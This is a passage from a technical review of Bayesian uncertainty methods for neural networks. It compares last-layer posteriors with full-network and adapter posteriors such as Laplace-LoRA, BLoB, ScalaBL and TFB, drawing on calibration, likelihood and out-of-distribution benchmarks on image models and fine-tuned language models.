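With that reading, these are the AUROCs for flagging unfamiliar images. The small networks on digits and clothes have two hidden layers, and each has the other's dataset as its unfamiliar images. The ResNets learned CIFAR-10 and have house numbers as theirs:

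| Method | Weights covered | Digits | Clothes | ResNet-44 | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | None | 0.919 | 0.846 | 0.885 | 0.924 |
| Laplace | Last layer | 0.924 | 0.850 | 0.895 | 0.934 |
| Laplace, Kronecker | Last layer | 0.923 | 0.849 | 0.894 | 0.933 |
| Laplace, diagonal | All | 0.932 | 0.872 | 0.860 | 0.923 |
| Laplace, Kronecker | All | 0.971 | 0.909 | 0.855 | 0.917 |
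| Laplace, sampled | All | – | – | 0.899 | 0.944 |
| ELLA | All | 0.919 | 0.846 | 0.885 | 0.924 |
| VaLLA | All | 0.919 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.960 |

The Kronecker version of the full posterior did much better than the last-layer version on digits and clothes. On both ResNets, which are larger networks, it did worse than the last-layer version and worse than the network alone. This loss seems to come from the Kronecker approximation and not from including the earlier weights. The sampled version, which doesn't simplify the covariance in this way, did slightly better than the last-layer version on both ResNets, and VaLLA did clearly better.

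The Kronecker approximation made almost no difference when applied only to the last layer. When applied to the whole network, it also ignores all correlations between weights in different layers. An accurate posterior over a few weights can be more useful than a rough one over all of them.

The closer approximations are slow. On ResNet-44, the last-layer approximation took about one second on the test set, VaLLA took 273 seconds, and the sampled version took about 42 minutes.

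On digits, the Kronecker version of the full posterior flagged unfamiliar images better than the last-layer approximation did, but it was too uncertain about familiar ones. Its negative log-likelihood on familiar images was 0.102, compared with 0.070 for the last layer, and its calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.009.

On three large regression datasets (flight delays, the release years of songs, and taxi trips), the Kronecker versions of the last-layer and full posteriors had almost the same negative log-likelihoods, equal to three decimals on the first two and 0.02 apart on the third. Two other approximations to the full posterior, VaLLA and ELLA, differed far more from each other. On the release years, VaLLA scored 3.485 and ELLA 4.020 (lower is better), with the last layer in between at 3.648. Whether the whole network appears to help or hurt therefore depends on which approximation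 is compared with the last layer.

Bergna and colleagues use the earlier layers differently, keeping every weight fixed and attaching uncertainty to the activations of a hidden layer. The variance grows with the distance between an input's activations and those stored for the training data, and the method passes it forward through the rest of the network. Its faster version scored 0.963 on digits, 0.941 on clothes, 0.931 on ResNet-44 and 0.953 on ResNet-56, higher than the last-layer approximation each time, and took about three seconds to process the test set on the ResNets. It also had the best likelihood on all three regression datasets. Hidden layers therefore hold information that a last-layer posterior misses about how unfamiliar an input is, and a method can use it without a posterior over their weights. Bergna and colleagues also tried the method on a LLaMA language model, but that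 test concerns uncertainty about generated text.

### Size, ranking and approximation quality

The claim that last-layer methods underestimate uncertainty is mostly about the amount of uncertainty. By construction, these methods give less uncertainty than the full network does with the same prior. Whether they give too little for the model's actual errors depends on the prior precision, which a user can adjust without changing the earlier layers.

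Size alone can produce gains like those on the regression datasets. If every predicted standard deviation is too small by a factor $c$, the negative log-likelihood rises by

$$\frac{c^2-1}{2} - \ln c.$$

At $c = 1.58$ this is 0.29, the whole improvement that Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues report on Concrete. Their account of the regression tests describes choosing the noise variance on validation data, which should already have corrected part of any such shortfall, but it mentions no search over the prior precision. On the same dataset, Wilson and colleagues fitted a scale to each method and found no benefit from the full network. The last layer scored −0.561 and the full network −0.316, with a spread between runs wide enough to cover the gap. (The two papers' likelihoods are on different scales because only one of them standardised the targets.)

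The corrected version still needs to be compared with a plain last layer whose prior precision has been tuned. If the plain layer did as well on Concrete and the wheel bandit, the correction would just be a convenient way of choosing the prior. If it did worse, the pattern in $A$ would be adding information.

The rise in AUROC from 0.88 to 0.96 on wine is better evidence of a change in ranking than any of the likelihoods, because rescaling all the variances would not have produced it, though a different prior precision might have. The full-network method's lead on unfamiliar images in the experiments of Wilson and colleagues is also a difference in ranking, and there both methods used the same features and the same trained network. The digits and clothes results of Bergna and colleagues are harder to interpret because their main score, the entropy of the averaged prediction, changes with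 the size of the variances. The last-layer posterior's score was almost the same as the plain network's, so its variances may have been too small.

The results of the two ICML papers could both hold, although their titles seem to conflict. Wilson and colleagues compare the last layer with the full network after fitting the scale of each. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues compare the last layer with a wider version of itself. If the features predict the earlier-layer gradients, as Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues assume, full-network linearisation is almost the same as a last-layer posterior with a wider prior. The two methods would then differ little once each had a suitable scale, which would explain the result of Wilson and colleagues.

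That premise is most likely to hold for familiar inputs, where the least-squares fit has examples to learn from, and it fails for the deckchair. The evidence gives little reason to compute uncertainty over the full network for errors on familiar inputs. For unfamiliar inputs, it suggests a modest advantage on image networks if the approximation is good, but none of these papers tested this on a language model. The experiments also didn't isolate the inputs on which the two posteriors must disagree, which have nearly the same features as the training data but different gradients. Someone could find such inputs for any trained network by searching for unfamiliar examples whose features are close to those of a familiar example.

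## Adapter posteriors in fine-tuned language models

Apart from one small test on GPT-2, the evidence so far comes from image and regression networks. Much of the Bayesian work on larger language models uses adapter posteriors. Like full-network linearisation, these include the earlier layers, but they cover a few million weights instead of several billion. Experiments with adapters are therefore a good way to test whether uncertainty about the earlier layers matters in language models.

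An adapter posterior can capture only part of a fine-tuned model's uncertainty because it treats the pretrained weights as known. It represents the uncertainty about changes to the model that remains given the fine-tuning data. If the model learned a false fact in pretraining, the posterior does not include uncertainty about the text that the fact came from.

### How Laplace-LoRA works

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, introduced Laplace-LoRA, the first Bayesian method designed for adapter weights. It starts from an ordinary fine-tuned model and leaves its weights unchanged:

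1. Fit a Laplace approximation to the adapter weights, using the curvature of the loss on the fine-tuning data.
2. For a new question, compute the gradient of each answer's logit with respect to the adapter weights. Together with the covariance from step 1, these gradients give a Gaussian over the logits.
3. Draw sets of logits from that Gaussian, turn each set into probabilities and average them.

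Step 2 is full-network linearisation without the gradients for the pretrained weights. It can separate the striped deckchair from the zebras if their gradients with respect to the adapters differ.

The curvature is the hard part because the full matrix for about six million adapter weights would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues ignore correlations between different weight matrices and approximate the curvature block for each one as a Kronecker product of two factors, one describing the weight matrix's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its outputs.

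Even this factored form takes too much memory for an adapter. An 8 by 4,096 adapter matrix has an 8 by 8 factor and a 4,096 by 4,096 factor. The larger factor has 16.8 million entries, as many as the pretrained weight matrix that LoRA avoids training. Yang and colleagues therefore keep only its leading directions. Ten directions take 40,960 numbers, and they update these directions one vector at a time so that they never have to build the large factor.

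On Llama-2-7B, fitting the Laplace-LoRA posterior added 1–5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning and 2–14% to the time. The added time covers ten separate curvature estimates, and Yang and colleagues expect a single estimate to add about 1%. Using the posterior takes more resources, because each prediction requires gradients through the model. Samplawski and colleagues found that Laplace-LoRA used far more memory during prediction than any other method they measured, and that its memory use grew fastest with model size.

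### A narrow last-layer baseline

Yang and colleagues put adapters on the query and value matrices of the attention layers and on the output layer. Their last-layer version covers only the output layer's adapter and treats that layer's pretrained weights as fixed, so it is narrower than the last-layer posteriors in the earlier sections.

The linearised formula shows how much narrower. For one answer, let $b$ be its row of the adapter matrix $B$ and $w_0$ its pretrained weights. The logit is $w_0^\top\phi + b^\top A\phi$, and its variance before any data is

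$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\lVert A\phi\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2\right).$$

An ordinary last-layer posterior starts from $\lVert\phi\rVert^2/\lambda$. In the adapter version, the first term depends on the features only through the eight numbers in $A\phi$. The second term depends on every feature, but LoRA initializes $B$ at zero, so $\lVert b\rVert^2$ may still be small after fine-tuning.

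In the zebra regression, a rank-one adapter with $A = (1,0)$ and $b = 0.1$ gives the zebras a variance of 0.0099 after training, the same as with the ordinary last layer. The leopard's variance is also 0.0099, compared with 0.50 with the ordinary last layer, so the posterior is no more uncertain about the one leopard than about the hundred zebras. A real adapter has eight directions and random starting values, and would rarely miss a feature this completely. Still, a poor result for this baseline doesn't necessarily mean that an ordinary last-layer posterior would do as badly.

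### Prior precision from the training data

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six sets of multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. Besides Winogrande, they used ARC and OpenBookQA, which contain school science questions, and BoolQ, which asks about short passages. Yang and colleagues first chose the prior precision by maximising the marginal likelihood on the training data. Calibration errors here are in percentage points, and NLL is the negative log-likelihood:

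| Dataset (training questions) | Calibration error: plain | Last layer | All adapters | NLL: plain | Last layer | All adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande small (640) | 31.2 | 22.8 | 2.1 | 3.15 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge (1,119) | 31.0 | 18.2 | 7.4 | 3.28 | 1.21 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy (2,251) | 13.4 | 11.6 | 5.4 | 1.26 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Winogrande medium (2,558) | 23.0 | 22.6 | 7.4 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.63 |
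| OpenBookQA (4,957) | 16.1 | 15.8 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ (9,427) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The posterior over all adapters does far better than the last-layer version on every dataset except BoolQ, where the plain model was already fairly well calibrated. Yang and colleagues conclude that covering all the adapters is important.

Much of this gap reflects the overall level of uncertainty. On small Winogrande, the model answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Reporting 67% confidence for every answer would give an NLL of 0.63, which accounts for all but 0.03 of the improvement from 3.15 to 0.60. On medium Winogrande, reporting 73% confidence for every answer would give 0.58, better than the 0.63 from all adapters. Neither measure in the table directly shows how well the uncertainty ranks answers by how likely they are to be wrong, and Yang and colleagues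 give no AUROC for flagging errors.

They also measured how much each part of the network contributed to the spread of the logits. Almost all of the spread came from the adapters in the earlier layers. The last-layer posterior produced far less on its own, which they consider a likely reason for its poor results.

The posterior did not need to cover the adapters in every layer. Yang and colleagues found no conclusive trend in calibration as it covered more layers, although going beyond eight usually improved the likelihood. On small Winogrande, the calibration error was 6.4 with eight layers and 2.0 with 24, but on ARC-Challenge it was 3.6 with eight and 7.2 with 24.

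Maximizing the marginal likelihood can also produce too much uncertainty. With Mistral-7B, another model of the same size, the calibration error on ARC-Challenge rose from 16.1 to 29.4 points with a last-layer posterior and to 21.8 with a posterior over all adapters. NLL fell by half in both cases, so the posteriors had probably replaced overconfidence with underconfidence. Samplawski and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they applied Laplace-LoRA to the newer Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on ARC-Challenge rose from 7.9 to 42.9 points. Because the model answered 88% of the questions correctly, an error that large must come mainly from low confidence.

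### Prior precision from held-out data

Yang and colleagues then held back 20% of each training set, which is only 128 questions for small Winogrande. They used these questions to choose the prior precision and to fit the temperature for temperature scaling:

| Dataset | Calibration error: temperature scaling | Last layer | All adapters | NLL: temperature scaling | Last layer | All adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
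| Winogrande small | 12.8 | 11.6 | 7.8 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4.6 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Winogrande medium | 6.3 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| OpenBookQA | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

On small Winogrande, the advantage of using all adapters over only the last layer shrank from 20.7 points to 3.8. The last layer now had the lower calibration error on three datasets, though by margins no larger than the spread between runs. The features and the role of the earlier layers had not changed; the main difference was that the last-layer posterior now had a suitable scale.

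Yang and colleagues disagree, noting that the tuned last-layer posterior is much wider than Bayesian reasoning would suggest, since most of the uncertainty should come from the earlier layers. That is a fair objection to calling it an accurate posterior, but it matters less to someone who only needs good probabilities.

Using all adapters still gave the lowest NLL on every dataset, by 0.01 to 0.08 compared with using the last layer. This is the best evidence in the experiments that the earlier adapters contribute something beyond size. Part of the largest gap, on ARC-Challenge, may come from accuracy, which was 66.9% with all adapters and 66.1% with the last layer. Accuracy can differ because averaging over sampled logits can change the top answer when there are more than two options.

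A second comparison suggests that the posterior's detailed shape had little effect on these scores. Yang and colleagues also tried a diagonal version, which treats every adapter weight as independent. When the prior precision was set from the training data, this version was unreliable, and on BoolQ it raised the calibration error from 4.0 to 17.0. When the precision was set from held-out data, its NLL was within 0.01 of the Kronecker version's on all six datasets. Correlations between weights help determine which inputs get more variance, but removing them barely changed the result once the overall size of the variance was right.

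Tuning on held-out data did not always make the last-layer approximation well calibrated. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The base version had a calibration error of 22.8 without any correction, 16.4 with a Bayesian approximation over the last layer, 5.5 with one over all adapters, and 5.8 with temperature scaling. Since temperature scaling did almost as well as the approximation over all adapters, the last layer again seems to have added too little uncertainty.

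Lowering the prior precision cannot always produce enough variance. In the regression example, a hundred zebras determine the first weight so well that the predictive variance for zebras never exceeds 1/100, however small $\lambda$ becomes. A posterior over more weights can vary in more ways on familiar inputs. Yang and colleagues do not say whether this limit or an imperfect search for the precision caused the RoBERTa result.

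### Questions from other subjects

To test shifted data, Yang and colleagues took the Llama model that they had fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and gave it other questions. ARC resembles the training data. The rest come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and differ more. The table gives calibration errors for both ways of setting the prior precision:

| Test questions | Training data: last layer | Training data: all adapters | Held-out: temperature scaling | Held-out: last layer | Held-out: all adapters |
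|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 21.3 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 14.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Computer science | 30.3 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 12.6 | 14.5 |
| Engineering | 39.7 | 25.5 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| Law | 33.6 | 24.7 | 22.7 | 15.7 | 23.9 |
| Health | 33.5 | 17.9 | 17.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |

When the precision is set using the training data, the posterior over all adapters does much better than the last-layer posterior in every row. When it is set using held-out data, the posterior over all adapters is slightly better on the two ARC sets but worse on all four MMLU subjects. Yet uncertainty about the earlier layers should help most on these subjects, if unfamiliar questions produce unusual gradients.

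The reversal is weak evidence that a last-layer posterior detects unfamiliar questions. That posterior may just have been wider overall, which improves calibration whenever the model is overconfident. The listed spread between runs is zero for both Bayesian methods, so we can't tell how stable the differences are. The model also answered only about 37% of the law questions correctly. Giving each of the four options a probability of 25% would have scored an NLL of 1.39, better than the last layer (1.49), temperature scaling (1.65) and all adapters (1.68).

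### Learned and training-free posteriors

Later methods avoid estimating curvature. BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop) learns a mean and a variance for every weight in $A$ during fine-tuning, but only a single value for every weight in $B$. Each training step samples one $A$ from the learned distribution, runs the model with it and updates the means, variances and $B$ by gradient descent. The objective rewards a good fit to the data and penalises the learned distribution's distance from the prior, as in the variational last layer of Harrison and colleagues.

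Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, present ScalaBL, which has far fewer random numbers. It puts a vector $s$ of $r$ scaling factors between the two adapter matrices, where $r$ is the adapter's rank:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A.$$

ScalaBL treats only $s$ as random, so for a layer with 3,584 inputs and a rank of 8 it learns eight means and eight variances, while BLoB learns 28,672 variances. This reduction let Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues apply ScalaBL to a model with 32 billion weights. Earlier adapter posteriors had been applied only to models with up to seven billion.

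Because of this compression, ScalaBL's random factors can strengthen or weaken the changes that fine-tuning learned but cannot introduce new ones. If an input $x$ to a layer satisfies $Ax = 0$, every posterior sample gives the same output at that layer. In BLoB, noise in the individual weights of $A$ can still change the output. $Ax$ is rarely exactly zero, but an unfamiliar question that hardly activates the adapters may still get very little uncertainty from ScalaBL.

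Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) adds noise to an already trained adapter. It first rewrites $B$ and $A$ without changing their product, so that $B$ consists of separate directions with known strengths. It then adds more noise to the rows of $A$ that feed the weaker directions, so that the noise is equally strong in all of them. A single number sets the overall noise level for the whole model, and TFB searches for the largest value that keeps the loss on a chosen dataset almost unchanged.

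TFB does not track which directions the fine-tuning data covered. The noise it adds at a layer depends only on the length of that layer's input, so a zebra at $(1,0)$ and a leopard at $(0,1)$ receive the same amount. Any difference in their final uncertainty must come from how strongly the later layers respond to the noise. That difference may still be informative, but it is closer to a measure of robustness than to a count of relevant examples.

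| Method | Random quantities | How the method sets their spread |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | All weights in $A$ and $B$ | Curvature and prior precision |
| BLoB | All weights in $A$ | Learned during fine-tuning |
| ScalaBL | One scaling factor per rank | Learned during fine-tuning |
| TFB | All weights in $A$ | One search after fine-tuning |

The ScalaBL paper compares its method with plain fine-tuning, ensembles, dropout, Laplace-LoRA and BLoB, but not with a last-layer posterior. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, the 2026 benchmark for these methods, also has no last-layer baseline, although its software can run one. The benchmark can therefore show whether adapter posteriors are useful, but not whether they are more useful than a last-layer posterior.

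### Bayesian Adaptation Gym

Samplawski and colleagues ran nine methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and on versions that also accept images. They mainly criticize earlier work for using datasets that leave too little room for improvement from fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B got 91.2% right before fine-tuning and 91.8% after. (A more detailed table lists 91.2% after fine-tuning, which would mean no gain.) They describe Bayesian adaptation on such data as a "very expensive and complex in-distribution calibration process".

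If fine-tuning barely changes the answers, most of the remaining errors come from the pretrained weights, and an adapter posterior doesn't represent uncertainty about those weights. The posterior can still lower the model's confidence, but dividing the logits by a single temperature can do that too.

The table gives NLL for Qwen3-8B. The two Winogrande columns use the same test questions, and the larger training set has 10,234 questions instead of 640:

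| Method | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Winogrande, small | Winogrande, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.833 | 0.350 | 2.614 | 0.362 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.277 | 0.221 | 0.583 | 0.369 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.640 | 0.285 | 1.803 | 0.358 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.853 | 0.245 | 0.605 | 0.338 |
| BLoB | 0.258 | 0.217 | 0.613 | 0.356 |
| ScalaBL | 0.264 | 0.210 | 0.648 | 0.390 |
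| TFB | 0.578 | 0.268 | 1.867 | 0.361 |

Temperature scaling came close to the best adapter posterior on the first two datasets and beat all of the posteriors on small Winogrande, where no method got its log loss down to the 0.55 that a constant confidence of 76% would score. With the larger training set, plain fine-tuning was nearly as good as the best Bayesian method.

NLL may understate what BLoB adds on small Winogrande, because a few very confident errors can dominate it. The Brier score, for which lower is better, sums the squared differences between the probabilities and the true outcome, which limits the penalty for each answer. BLoB scored 0.341 and temperature scaling scored 0.366. A constant confidence equal to BLoB's accuracy would score 0.353, so BLoB's probabilities contain some information about individual questions.

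The benchmark fitted temperature scaling on 30,164 held-out Winogrande questions, 47 times as many as in the small training set. That many labelled questions would be better used for training. But temperature scaling needs few examples because it fits only one number, and it was also competitive when Yang and colleagues had only 128.

TFB stayed overconfident on small Winogrande, probably because Samplawski and colleagues set its noise using the training set and allowed the loss there to change by only 0.3%. A model that fits its training questions almost perfectly has a tiny loss on them, so this limit permits little noise.

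Bayesian methods did not necessarily do better on new datasets that left more room for improvement through fine-tuning. In one dataset, the model must identify which of four formulas produced a plotted curve. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples raised the eight-billion-weight image model's accuracy from 67.3% to 96.6% and left it well calibrated. Its NLL was 0.092, compared with 0.090 for temperature scaling, 0.102 for BLoB and 0.141 for ScalaBL.

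ScalaBL did better on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams that has only 1,465 training examples. Its accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 51.3% for plain fine-tuning, and it cut NLL from 4.757 to 1.072. Temperature scaling cut NLL to 1.136. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adaptation helps most when the base model has learned little about a task and there are few training examples.

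### Shifted data in the benchmark

For a shift like the one in Yang and colleagues' tests, Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on OpenBookQA and tested it on five MMLU subjects. These are the NLLs:

| Method | Biology | Computer science | Chemistry | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.558 | 1.230 | 1.063 | 1.638 | 1.692 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.387 | 0.764 | 0.710 | 1.028 | 0.965 |
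| Laplace-LoRA | 0.412 | 0.844 | 0.784 | 1.042 | 0.992 |
| BLoB | 0.336 | 0.949 | 0.852 | 1.115 | 1.215 |
| ScalaBL | 0.304 | 0.861 | 0.734 | 1.053 | 1.039 |
| TFB | 0.422 | 0.984 | 0.921 | 1.321 | 1.291 |

Temperature scaling, which Samplawski and colleagues fitted on familiar questions and which has no mechanism for detecting unfamiliar ones, was best on four of the five subjects. The adapter posteriors did not raise the probability of the right answer as much, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they supply the extra uncertainty needed on shifted questions. On the smallest model, however, BLoB or ScalaBL beat temperature scaling on most subjects, so the result depends on the base model.

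They consider this kind of test poor because performance on MMLU depends so much on pretraining. In a more controlled test, they trained models on logical formulas and tested them on the same kind of problem drawn as a circuit. Qwen3-4B failed to transfer. Almost every method got 61.3% of the circuits right, and most showed no variation between runs, which suggests that the model gave the same answer every time.

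Temperature scaling improved NLL slightly on the familiar formulas, from 0.288 to 0.286, but worsened it on the circuits, from 0.773 to 0.848. It had evidently increased the model's confidence, which was appropriate only for the formulas. BLoB and TFB did better on the circuits, at 0.676 and 0.650. On Qwen3-8B, however, TFB was the worst method for this shift, at 0.668, while BLoB scored 0.583 and raised accuracy from 64.5% to 74.0%. Adapter posteriors can therefore do better than temperature scaling when the input format changes, but no single method did so reliably.

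In the same benchmark, Samplawski and colleagues added increasing random noise to radiology scans and measured the entropy of the model's wrong answers. BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA produced much higher entropy than plain fine-tuning did, and temperature scaling was again competitive. But this measure covers only wrong answers, so a method can score well by being more uncertain about everything. A doctor deciding which scans to check would also need low uncertainty for the right answers.

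### Choosing what to label

The adapter posteriors had their clearest success in active learning. Samplawski and colleagues used the curve-and-formula task and retrained the model from scratch after each round of labelling. The Bayesian methods selected the examples on which their samples disagreed most, and the other methods selected those with the highest entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had better NLL than the rest. ScalaBL did especially well, while BLoB did about as well as leaving dropout on at test time.

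Selecting examples requires a good ranking, but this result does not supply the missing evidence that adapter posteriors rank inputs well, because each method also makes the final predictions. Models fine-tuned on a few dozen examples tend to be overconfident, so a Bayesian method could have the best NLL even if it had selected its examples at random. A test of the ranking alone would let each method select examples and then train the same ordinary model on each selection.

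ScalaBL's strong results also need independent confirmation, because ScalaBL and the benchmark share four authors. The benchmark paper suggests that using so few random numbers helps ScalaBL when data are scarce, and that Laplace-LoRA's curvature estimate may be poor with so few examples.

### Where a variational last layer did well

The main evidence for last-layer methods in fine-tuning comes from *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023), which tested Bayesian methods on large networks under realistic data shifts. For large transformers fine-tuned on text, a variational posterior over the last layer gave much better accuracy than the other methods. Ensembles, which had helped in most of the other experiments, did not help here.

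Ensembles also helped little in the adapter experiments. On small Winogrande, an ensemble of three adapters reduced the calibration error of Yang and colleagues' model only from 31.2 to 24.7. Models that start from the same pretrained weights and are trained on the same few examples tend to make the same mistakes, so their disagreement reveals little about where they are wrong.

The success of the last layer is harder to interpret because it was a gain in accuracy, while the best calibration in those language experiments came from SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through. Training with random last-layer weights can improve accuracy because it also changes the features, but a posterior fitted after training cannot do so for a two-class model because it leaves the predicted class unchanged. The result therefore supports fine-tuning with variational last layers,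 but provides little evidence about whether a last-layer posterior added to a finished model would flag its errors.

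## Uncertainty about generated text and images

In most of the adapter experiments, the model chose from a short list of answers. A model that writes its own answer can express the same fact in many ways, so it has no fixed set of answers to spread probability over. An uncertainty estimate can then describe the next token, the whole output, or whether a claim in the output is true.

### Tokens, outputs and claims

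Suppose a user asks when a small bridge opened, and the right answer is 1874. The table shows three ways a model might respond and the entropy of each in bits. The four wordings each begin with a different token.

| What the model writes | First token | Whole output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right year, in four equally likely wordings | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One wording, with four equally likely years | 0 | 2 | 2 |
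| One wording, always with the same wrong year | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy of a model's whole output does not distinguish uncertainty about phrasing from uncertainty about fact. It is the same whether the model splits its probability equally among four wordings of one answer or among four different years in the same wording. In the second case, the first token does not reveal the uncertainty about the year. A model that always gives the same wrong year in the same words has zero entropy by any measure.

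The last column is semantic entropy, a widely used score for detecting made-up answers:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, often ten or twenty.
2. Use a language model to check which answers imply each other, and group those that do.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, $-\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$, where $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$.

Semantic entropy is computed from samples that all come from one setting of the weights, so it involves no posterior over them. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) applies Bayesian methods, but only to estimate the entropy from fewer samples (41% fewer on average).

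Differences in wording can also hide agreement between several fine-tuned versions of a model. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) trained five adapters to answer questions about a passage. One adapter wrote its answers in lower case and the others capitalised theirs, so the first token almost never determined the answer, even when the adapters agreed on it.

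### Which data the posterior describes

A posterior describes the uncertainty that remains given a particular set of data. For a language model, that set could be its pretraining text, its fine-tuning examples, or other text chosen for estimating the curvature. Developers rarely release the pretraining text, even when they publish the weights (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026, *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*), so outsiders have to use other text in its place.

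The choice of stand-in affects which inputs appear uncertain. Grünefeld and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to sort posts from 20 online newsgroups, then estimated the curvature from one subject area at a time. Each estimate gave too little uncertainty on its own subject. After correcting for overall scale, the estimate from computing posts alone gave 0.28 times the full-data uncertainty on computing and 1.88 times the full-data uncertainty on political and religious discussion. A low variance may therefore mean only that a question resembles the stand-in text.

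### Last-layer variance after pretraining

If someone did have all the pretraining text, the variance formula would show how much uncertainty the last layer had left. With unit noise, $r$ features and $n$ training examples, the average variance over the training inputs is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i)^\top S\,\phi(x_i) = \frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(S\,\Phi^\top\Phi\right) = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda}.$$

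The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The numbers $s_j$ are the eigenvalues of $\Phi^\top\Phi$, which measure how much data there is along each direction in feature space. When the prior is weak compared with the data, each fraction in the last sum is close to 1 and the average variance is about

$$\frac{r}{n}.$$

In the zebra example this gives 2/101, or 0.020. The exact average is 0.015, because one leopard is too little data to outweigh the prior in its direction.

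For a model with 4,096 features, 10,000 examples leave an average variance of 0.41, or a standard deviation of 0.64. If the model gives a yes-or-no answer a probability of 50%, a change of one standard deviation in the logit would move it to about 35% or 65%. With ten trillion tokens, each counting as one example, the variance is $4\times10^{-10}$, and one standard deviation moves the probability by about 0.0005 percentage points. The variance differs by a factor of a billion even if the network and its features are identical, because the two posteriors use different amounts of data.

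A real language model gets less information from each token than this regression assumes. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, but even if only one in a thousand counted, the variance would be $4\times10^{-7}$. The softmax has a larger effect. The curvature for an output token adds up $p(1-p)$ over the training text, where $p$ is that token's predicted probability, and in a well-fitted model this sum is at most about the number of times the token occurs. A token that occurs a billion times therefore has an average variance of at least $4\times10^{-6}$ in the contexts where it is plausible. For a token that occurs only a thousand times, the prior still determines most of the 4,096 directions. A last-layer posterior can thus be uncertain about very rare tokens, but models usually write rare names using common tokens.

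None of this depends on whether the model has learned when the bridge opened. Just after "It opened in", the features probably resemble those at millions of other places where a year comes next, and the last layer has learned a very precise mapping from such features to years. If the model hasn't learned the right year, the problem is in the earlier layers, which a last-layer posterior treats as known. The uncertainty about the year is epistemic, because one more document could remove it, but this posterior leaves it out.

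### Near-zero curvature in LLaMA

Even tiny variances could rank inputs usefully, but last-layer Laplace did no better than chance when Bergna and colleagues used it to tell Wikipedia passages (WikiText-103) from passages from other web pages (OpenWebText). They applied it to LLaMA-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion weights and 3,072 features, and averaged the epistemic uncertainty over each passage. Because they had fitted the posterior on WikiText, the other web pages should have received more uncertainty.

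Their method, which attaches uncertainty to the activations of a hidden layer, did better. With about a thousand or more stored activation patterns from WikiText, it also beat the plain model's entropy at the best temperature. They found that temperature by searching on the test data, so no single rescaling of the logits could have matched the method. The method worked better in later layers, though performance dropped in the middle of the network.

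Bergna and colleagues found that their estimate of the last layer's curvature, $C$, was close to zero. The Laplace covariance $(C+\lambda I)^{-1}$ then stays near the prior's $I/\lambda$, and the variance of a logit is

$$v(x) \approx \frac{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}{\lambda}.$$

The training data no longer affect the variance. In the zebra example, the zebras, the leopard and the deckchair would all have a variance of 1. LLaMA's normalisation also keeps the feature vectors at similar lengths, so every token gets roughly the same variance. Any remaining differences in the final scores come from the model's ordinary logits, and if the prior is wide, random noise obscures those differences too.

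This is the opposite of what happens with ten trillion tokens, which leave almost no variance. The cause may be the vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The average token has a probability of 1/128,000, so $p(1-p)$ is tiny for nearly every token at nearly every position. A curvature estimate that averages over positions instead of summing would stay near zero however much text it used. If that is the cause, a different estimate might do better.

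The experiment covers one model, and it tests the style of a text, not its truth. A Wikipedia-style sentence about the bridge would count as familiar and a blog post as unfamiliar, whether or not the year was correct. Bergna and colleagues also note that OpenWebText is probably familiar to LLaMA itself. They measured distance from WikiText, which is only part of what the model has learned.

Grünefeld and colleagues argue that large networks should have a covariance close to the prior's, because such networks have high curvature in a few directions and almost none in the rest, where the prior dominates. They therefore give every weight the same variance, so the epistemic uncertainty of an answer depends only on how strongly its average token probability responds to changes in the weights.

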